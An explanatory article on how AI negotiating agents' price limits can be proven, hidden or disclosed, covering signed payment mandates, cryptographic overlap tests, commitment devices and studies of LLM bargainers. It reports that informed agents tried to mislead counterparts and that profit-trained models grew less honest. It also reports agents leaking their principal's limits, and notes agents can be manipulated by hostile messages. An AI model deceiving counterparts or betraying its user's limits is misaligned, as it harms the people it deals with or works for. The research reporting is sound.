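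The default settings, meant to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, are too loose for bargaining. They accept a reply even if the model did not properly choose just under half of its tokens. Someone could change only the price in "My final offer is $65" and stay well within that limit. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, but one altered number in a long message could still pass. Song, an independent researcher, also has not yet proved that the fastest version keeps everything else hidden.

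### Signing the mandate

The seller can check a signed mandate without inspecting the model. The buyer writes "My agent may pay up to $80 for this desk until Friday" and adds a digital signature, which makes any change to those words detectable. Signing takes almost no effort, and the seller has to trust only that the signing key is hers and that nobody has stolen it. He learns what the agent is authorized to pay, which may differ from what it has been told to pay. She may have told it to stop at $75, and she could sign another mandate for $95 tomorrow.

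Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed mandates to control what shopping agents can spend. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the Alliance will review the protocol and develop it further. AP2 is still at version 0.2. Google has published working code samples, but it is unclear how many shops use the protocol.

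AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open or closed. If the buyer won't be present for the purchase, she approves open mandates that set conditions. When the agent finds a suitable deal, it uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that specific purchase.

Spending limits go in the open Payment Mandate. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines one field, `payment.amount_range`, for the highest and lowest permitted price of a purchase, and another, `payment.budget`, for the total cost of repeated purchases. The desk buyer's maximum would be entered as 8000, because the price field counts in cents. One short example in the specification uses 100.50 there, although the definition requires a whole number of cents. In a longer example, the limit is $200 and the agent pays $199.

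The buyer approves these terms on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model. Either she signs the open mandate with her own key or the company that provides the agent signs it. If the company signs, everyone who relies on the mandate has to trust that the company obtained her consent.

The merchant normally doesn't see the limit. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the buyer's payment details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks the mandate, as do the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which can restrict the shops and items but has no field for a maximum price. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires salted hashes so that nobody can guess the details an agent withholds.

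However, the documentation allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor, and such a merchant might see the $80. This would usually happen too late to affect that sale, because the agent presents the mandate after settling on a price, but the merchant could still use the figure when the buyer came back for a chair.

AP2 therefore gives payment companies strong evidence of a spending limit and tries to keep that limit from the seller, but it offers no evidence about the agent's prompt. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hostile messages from manipulating an agent, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker and have ordinary code enforce the limit. A payment above the mandate's $80 limit would fail whether the desk buyer's prompt set the limit at $60 or $95.

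She could show the seller her mandate, but he would have reason to doubt that $80 was final, because AP2 lets a merchant return an error that brings the user back to approve a purchase in person. This is a sensible safeguard for shoppers, but it also lets the seller ask for $95 and wait for the buyer to reconsider.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for participants in a payment to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do. If this let merchants see spending limits, buyers would lose some of the privacy that AP2 gives them.

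### Testing whether two limits overlap

If the desk buyer and the seller only want to know whether it is worth talking, they could give their limits to someone they both trust. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (2016) proposes a third party who collects both figures and lets the talks begin only if a deal is possible.

Secure two-party computation achieves the same result without the third party. *Privacy and Data Balkanization* (2020) gives a simple version in which the seller lists the prices he would accept, for example $70, $75, $80 and so on. Each side scrambles numbers by raising them to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime.

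Suppose the prime is 101, the buyer's secret power is 3 and the seller's is 7. The buyer turns her 80 into 31, and the seller turns that into 92. The seller turns the 80 on his list into 19, and the buyer turns that into 92 as well. The results match because the order of the two powers doesn't matter. From the match, they know that her $80 is on his list, although neither has sent the other a readable price. The seller should shuffle the list first, or the position of the match would reveal his floor. They would also need a much larger prime, because with 101 anyone could find the secret powers by trying them all.

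The agents in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* run an overlap test by comparing encrypted numbers. The test adds 120 milliseconds on a high-end device and raises the success rate of negotiations by 8 per cent. The rate rises because hopeless talks never start, so the test doesn't necessarily lead to more desks being sold.

These methods hide each side's number but can't ensure that it is that side's true limit. The seller, whose floor is $70, could enter $79. If the answer is yes, he learns that the buyer will pay at least $79, and he can hold out for that. If he can repeat the test with other numbers, he can find her exact limit. With whole-dollar limits from $1 to $128, seven tests would be enough. The two sides should therefore run the test only once, using figures they have already committed to. This would keep him from searching for her limit, but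 the figure he enters could still be false.

If the computation also sets the price, a party can gain from lying in a different way. Suppose it splits the difference between the buyer's limit of $80 and the seller's limit of $70, so the desk sells for $75. A buyer who entered $72 instead would pay only $71. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) addresses this problem for a hacker and a victim bargaining over a ransom. It combines garbled circuits, a method for calculating a joint result from hidden inputs, with pricing rules designed to make honesty each side's best policy on average. Under the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, any such rules must either prevent some worthwhile deals or require outside money.

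*Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* uses a penalty to discourage failed talks. If the limits overlap but the two sides don't agree in time, the third party forces the sale. For example, a buyer whose stated limit is $80 pays $80, a seller whose stated limit is $70 receives $70, and the community keeps the other $10. If the buyer had entered $100 to make sure the limits overlapped, she would risk paying $100. The penalty works only if both sides accept the third party's power to enforce a sale.

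### What no inspection of the software can establish

Suppose the seller could verify the weights, the whole prompt, the scaffold, and the absence of later messages. The buyer might still value the desk at $100 but have written $80 in the prompt, since principals often give their agents a stricter limit than their own. Every check would succeed, because the agent's limit really is $80.

She can also replace the agent. If the talks fail at $80, she can start a new agent with a limit of $95, send a friend, or visit the seller herself. To rule this out, she would have to bind herself as well as her software. She might leave $50 with a third party and forfeit it if she buys the desk for more than $80 by any means. The seller would then have to trust the third party, and someone would have to notice if her friend bought the desk for her. As with Schelling's bet, the people involved might also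 agree to cancel the arrangement.

Her outside option is harder still to prove. Suppose she says she won't pay more than $80 because a nearby shop sells the same desk at that price. Her agent could fetch the shop's web page from inside an enclave, which could provide evidence that the page showed $80 at that moment. It wouldn't prove that the shop had a desk in stock, or that she hadn't made the page herself. Song says that *FlashProve-Next* can't prove that outside tools' results are true.

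Likewise, a state could prove that its negotiating agent's prompt puts the chance of winning a war at 70 per cent, but not that the estimate is right or that the state's leaders believe it.

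## What happens to a negotiation when a limit becomes known?

Hidden limits can prevent a deal that would have suited both sides. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played a seller with a cost of 22.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played a buyer who would pay up to 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Each time the seller replied that the offer was below its cost, and the talks ended without a sale. In its private reasoning, the buyer had inferred from these replies that the cost was probably above 25.

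A buyer who knew the true cost could have ignored the bluff. It could also have offered 22.5 and refused to go higher, which would have left the seller with almost no profit. Disclosing a limit can therefore save a deal, but it can also give the other side most of the gain.

### When only one side knows both limits

In theory, a bargainer who knows both limits should take most of the surplus from one who doesn't. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this with five models, each bargaining with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price simultaneously. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's price was at least the seller's.

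Each model went through 80 negotiations under each of four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew only the range it came from. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting a failed deal as zero:

| Model | Both sides know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
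|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

With all five models, the side that knew less did better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side set an ambitious opening price and the informed side conceded towards it. This may be because a seller who knows the buyer's limit sees no point in asking for more, while a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit may start well below it.

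The informed agents did try to mislead. A judge model, GPT-5.2, scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Their average scores ranged from 1.0 to 1.3. The uninformed agents scored slightly above neutral for trust, yet still got the better prices.

The study also found that the less honest models earned no more than the others, but its design made this almost inevitable. Each model played both sides and nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so each model's average share had to be close to half.

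Deals closed in at least 97.5 per cent of negotiations under every condition. The study's price ranges always left room for a deal, so there were hardly any failures for better information to prevent. The high closing rate is therefore not evidence that knowing the limits is unimportant for reaching agreement.

### What training for profit changes

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to use the information it had. In one experiment they trained only the seller, which had access to both limits. The reward was the seller's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

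The first training method raised the average price by 35 per cent of the surplus, and the second raised it by 47 per cent. Under the second method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers, who had been taking 63 per cent of the surplus, now lost money on average. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 with the first method and by 0.72 with the second, although the reward depended only on profit.

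The seller's harder bargaining also led to fewer deals. Under the second method, the share of negotiations that ended in a sale fell by 28 percentage points, so the seller's average gain rose by only 18 per cent of the surplus, much less than the price did. Training an informed buyer had similar effects, lowering the price by about 45 per cent of the surplus and the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35.

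When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, the buyer and seller together gained less. With one of the training methods, their combined gain fell from 90 to 83 per cent of the surplus in negotiations where only the buyer knew both limits. These results all come from one small model that didn't reason at length before answering. Even so, someone who reveals a limit because today's models rarely exploit it may later face a model that does.

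### When both sides know everything

Erdogan and colleagues compared three levels of disclosure in ten models, each again bargaining with itself. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own limit. At the middle level, both also knew that a deal was possible, which is what a private test for overlapping limits would reveal. At the highest level, both knew both limits. The agents took turns sending two, four or six messages in total, and the agent sending the last message could only accept or reject.

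The study scores each outcome by how evenly it divides the surplus. If the seller's cost is *c*, the buyer's limit is *v* and the price is *p*, the score is

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and no deal scores 0.

When agents knew both limits, they reached more deals, but one side took nearly everything. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 70 per cent of negotiations when the agents knew only that one was possible, and in 93 per cent when they knew both limits. The average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, roughly the score for a 94–6 split. With six messages, xAI's Grok 4.7 went from 80 to 100 per cent agreement, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

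The agent that spoke first usually won. In a two-message game, that agent makes the only offer, which the other side must accept or reject. Under full disclosure, sellers played by GPT-5.1 took 97 per cent of the surplus when they made that offer and 0.4 per cent when they received it. In the longer games, the agent that starts also has the last chance to make an offer, so it keeps this advantage if it is willing to wait.

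In six-message games, GPT-5.1 did wait, and it used that last chance in 57 per cent of negotiations under full disclosure, compared with 17 per cent when the agents knew only that a deal was possible. In 13 of the 17 full-disclosure negotiations where it did so, it demanded more than in its previous offer.

Other models used the extra messages to reach a compromise. Under full disclosure, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score, which counts failures as zero, for all of the ten models except GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

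Disclosure was most useful when there was little to divide. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. When the two limits were at most 15 apart, every pair scored higher under full disclosure than when the agents knew only that a deal was possible. When the limits were more than 35 apart, every pair that included GPT-5.1 scored lower under full disclosure. Exact figures help when the gap is narrow because few prices work and they are hard to find. With a wide gap, many prices work, and each side mainly learns from the figures how much it can demand.

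An agent that knows the other side's limit also needs a chance to use that knowledge. In two-message games where the seller made the offer, the seller gained more when it alone was told both limits than when both sides were told only that a deal was possible. This held for all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, knowing both limits left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

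Full disclosure can even prevent deals. In a separate experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price that they couldn't revise. Claude Opus 5.5's groups achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the participants ranked, and 64 per cent when they knew everyone's exact limits. With exact limits known, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so some pairs that should have traded didn't.

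Each model faced only 30 bargaining games at each level and length, and the study ran each game once, so small differences mean little. Because a deal was possible in every bargaining game, the results also don't show whether full disclosure helps agents abandon hopeless talks sooner, which might be one of its main benefits.

### What one sentence can cost

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured what happens when an agent tells the other side its principal's limit. In its test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, agents seek refunds, dispute bills and sell belongings for a simulated user, while a program plays the other side. Once an agent states the limit, the program offers exactly that amount and never improves the offer.

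Liu first tried a careful agent that follows fixed rules. It captured 70 per cent of the surplus a faithful agent could have obtained. After Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent captured none of that surplus, and its deal rate fell from 82 to 60 per cent. The program's rule guarantees that a disclosed limit becomes the price, so the zero is a worst case, not a measurement of how real opponents behave.

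Liu then added such a sentence to the first message from each of two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. The fairest comparison covers cases where the agent reached a deal both with and without the sentence and hadn't revealed the limit by itself. In those cases, the sentence cost the user 30 per cent of the surplus with Gemma and 32 per cent with Qwen. Across all cases where an acceptable deal existed, the deal rate fell by 18 percentage points with Gemma and 11 with Qwen, perhaps because the agents kept asking for more than the limit after the program had stopped changing its offer.

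Agents often reveal limits without any such intervention. The 17 open models that Liu tested revealed theirs in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, and 16 of them revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one case, an agent seeking a credit on an internet bill asked for $165, mentioned that it needed "an agreement at or above $145", and got $145.

Liu acknowledges that the program is harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a known limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained seller behaves more like Liu's program than their untrained models do.

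### When silence reveals the limit

A party that can prove its limit may have to, even if it would rather say nothing. Suppose a buyer wants a desk, and everyone knows the seller would accept $40. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be $60, $70, $80 or $90. The two always settle halfway between $40 and what the seller thinks the buyer's limit is.

If no buyer offered proof, the seller would assume the average limit, $75, and the price would be $57.50. A buyer with a limit of $60 can prove it and pay $50 instead, and one with a limit of $70 can pay $55. The seller then knows that a silent buyer must have a limit of $80 or $90, so the price for a silent buyer rises to $62.50. Now the buyer with a limit of $80 does better to prove it and pay $60. Only the buyer with a limit of $90 is left, so the seller can infer her limit from her silence.

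Economists call this process unravelling. When it works, the possibility of proof is enough to reveal every limit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes several ways it can fail, including when proof is expensive or when the other side is unsure whether a silent party could have proved anything. For example, a buyer may be silent only because its agent runs on hardware that can't attest to the agent's prompt.

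Unravelling also weakens when the other side takes everything it can. Suppose the desk seller makes a single offer and won't bargain. A buyer who proves that her limit is $60 then pays $60 and gains nothing, so she has no particular reason to prove it. What happens depends on how the seller interprets silence:

| Situation | Deals that fail | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
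| Nobody can prove a limit | 25% | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| Every buyer proves her limit | None | $0 | $35.00 |
| Only buyers with a limit of $60 prove it | None | $7.50 | $27.50 |

If buyers can't prove their limits, the seller does best by charging $70, though he loses every buyer with a limit of $60. If they can, and the seller assumes that any silent buyer has a limit of $90, every buyer might as well prove her limit, and the seller takes the whole surplus. If the seller expects buyers with limits above $60 to stay silent, he charges them $70 and charges $60 to those who prove they can't pay more. Every deal then goes through, and buyers keep as much of the surplus as they did when proof was impossible.

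*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations of this kind, in which a party would rather keep the other side uninformed. It finds that, in some equilibria, being able to disclose evidence leaves that party worse off than having none. A tool that lets buyers prove their limits may therefore hurt them, even if using it is voluntary.

### A country with a weak point

Sometimes the proof also exposes something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country A proposes a division, and if country B refuses, they fight. Only B knows whether its army is strong and which of two places is its weak point.

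Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. A strong B would win 70 per cent of the time, so it would accept no less than 60. A weak B would win 30 per cent of the time, so it would accept as little as 20. If A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong, it can offer 60 and keep 40 for certain. If it offers 20 instead, it keeps 80 if B is weak and gets an average of 20 from war if B is strong. That averages 65, so A offers 20 and accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

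A strong B could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also find its weak point. Suppose a sneak attack in the right place would gain A 5 and cost B 12, while an attack in the wrong place would cost A 8. Without an inspection, A has even odds of guessing the right place and would lose 1.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, A would raise its offer to 60 but would certainly attack, leaving B with 48, less than the 60 it expects from war. B therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights.

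A weak B would refuse too, so A learns nothing from a refusal and unravelling never starts. This obstacle would disappear if B could prove its strength without revealing anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for cases where proving B's strength also reveals another fact.

### Programs that read each other

The solution builds on program equilibrium, in which two players each choose a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. This can change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

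In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Anyone facing this program gets a payoff of 3 by submitting the same one and at most 1 by submitting anything else. So if both players submit it, they cooperate and neither has a reason to switch. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided promise can achieve this. If one player is bound to cooperate whatever happens, the other does best by defecting.

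An exact match is a fragile test, because two programs that behave identically may differ by a single character. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that instead search for mathematical proofs about each other's behavior. One cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it. Another cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If the second program can only search proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because any proof of that defection is longer.

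### Revealing a secret only to a matching program

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this idea to players with private information. Each player chooses what they call a commitment device, which determines both how the player acts and to whom it reveals its information. With two players, the device follows this rule:

- If the other player's device matches, reveal the information and follow the agreed plan.
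- Otherwise, reveal nothing and punish the other player.

For the two countries, the plan could give B 65 if its army is strong and 20 if its army is weak, and forbid A from attacking the weak point. If both countries use the device, B admits the inspectors and there is no war. A strong B gets 65 instead of 60, and a weak B still gets 20. A's average rises from 65 to 68.75.

If A instead chooses a device that would attack after the inspection, the device doesn't match B's, so B reveals nothing and fights. A then averages 50, which is worse than following the plan. The punishment works only if B keeps its weak point secret, because if A learned where it was, A could still profit from breaking the plan.

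The theorem states that such devices can support any feasible plan that gives each player, on average, at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to hold its payoff down without revealing their information to it. Some of these plans waste nothing, including the plan for A and B.

Without verified disclosure, a plan also has to make lying unprofitable. The plan for A and B would fail this test because a weak B could gain 45 by claiming to be strong. The inspection removes this problem because B's payoff depends on what the inspectors find. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result doesn't apply here because it concerns parties who can misreport their limits.

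DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that does this without requiring identical code. It simulates the other program to check whether that program would disclose its information and follow the plan. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability, ε, of cooperating without checking. A shared random signal makes them do so at the same time.

This shortcut makes the program slightly exploitable. A player who switches to a different program can gain at most

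*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where *u* is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, the most a player could gain is about 2 per cent of *u*.

### Separating the program from the secret

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, the program and the private information are separate. B's program contains instructions for a strong army and for a weak one, so A can read all of it without learning which B has. Similarly, if an AI agent's limit is only in its context, its developer could show the other side the weights and the scaffold's code while withholding the part of the prompt that contains the limit.

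In real systems, an agent's strategy may be hard to separate from its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that someone who receives an agent's source code may be able to read its private information there without revealing their own. They suggest designing agents in modules, so that a player can expose only the code for its strategy. Alternatively, both sides could put copies of their agents in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what their devices allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more.

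Even with a clean separation, the weights are hard for the other side to interpret. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so agents from different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* similarly objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that different implementations may be incompatible.

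DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume that players can't disclose anything false. This is a strong assumption for a reservation value, because an enclave can attest that a limit is in the prompt, but not that it is the principal's true limit. If a device receives a false limit as its private information, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. They say no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and commitment abilities they assume, and present the result as an ideal to work towards.

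### Conflict when nothing is hidden

Devices match only if their plans also match. If A's device would give a strong B 62 and B's device requires 68, the result could be war, even though both plans are better than fighting.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* focuses on disagreements of this kind. It is a June 2026 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies conflict between AI systems. The model leaves out private information. Two agents, Alice and Bob, choose bargaining programs that can respond to each other, and they may commit to some terms before settling on a complete program. Once each knows the other's program, they make their demands. If Alice has committed to demanding 50 per cent of a resource and Bob to demanding 70, each carries out its plan for disagreement, which may be to fight.

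Alice and Bob don't necessarily know about each other's commitments when they make their own, and DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they will reach an equilibrium. An agent may even choose not to find out what the other has committed to. Bob gains from committing to a high demand only if he expects Alice to learn of it and give way. So until she can make a commitment of her own, she might close the channel through which she would hear about his, and show him that she has done so. This is risky, because Bob might do the same.

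DiGiovanni accepts that real agents will have private information, but doesn't expect this to change much about the most promising remedies. His example is safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would have been without them. One version adds a renegotiation step that applies if the agents' original demands prove incompatible.

Some remedies of this kind would work without any disclosure, so B would not have to admit an inspector. Suppose A and B replace war with a contest that has the same odds but costs each side 5 instead of 10. If they otherwise bargain as before, a strong B averages 65 instead of 60, and A averages 25 instead of 20 against a strong B.

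However, a weak B would average 25 from the contest, so it would now have a reason to refuse A's offer of 20. If A raised its offer to 25 in response, A would average 62.5, less than the 65 it averaged when the alternative was war. A is guaranteed not to lose from the change only if B can commit to accepting the same offers as before.
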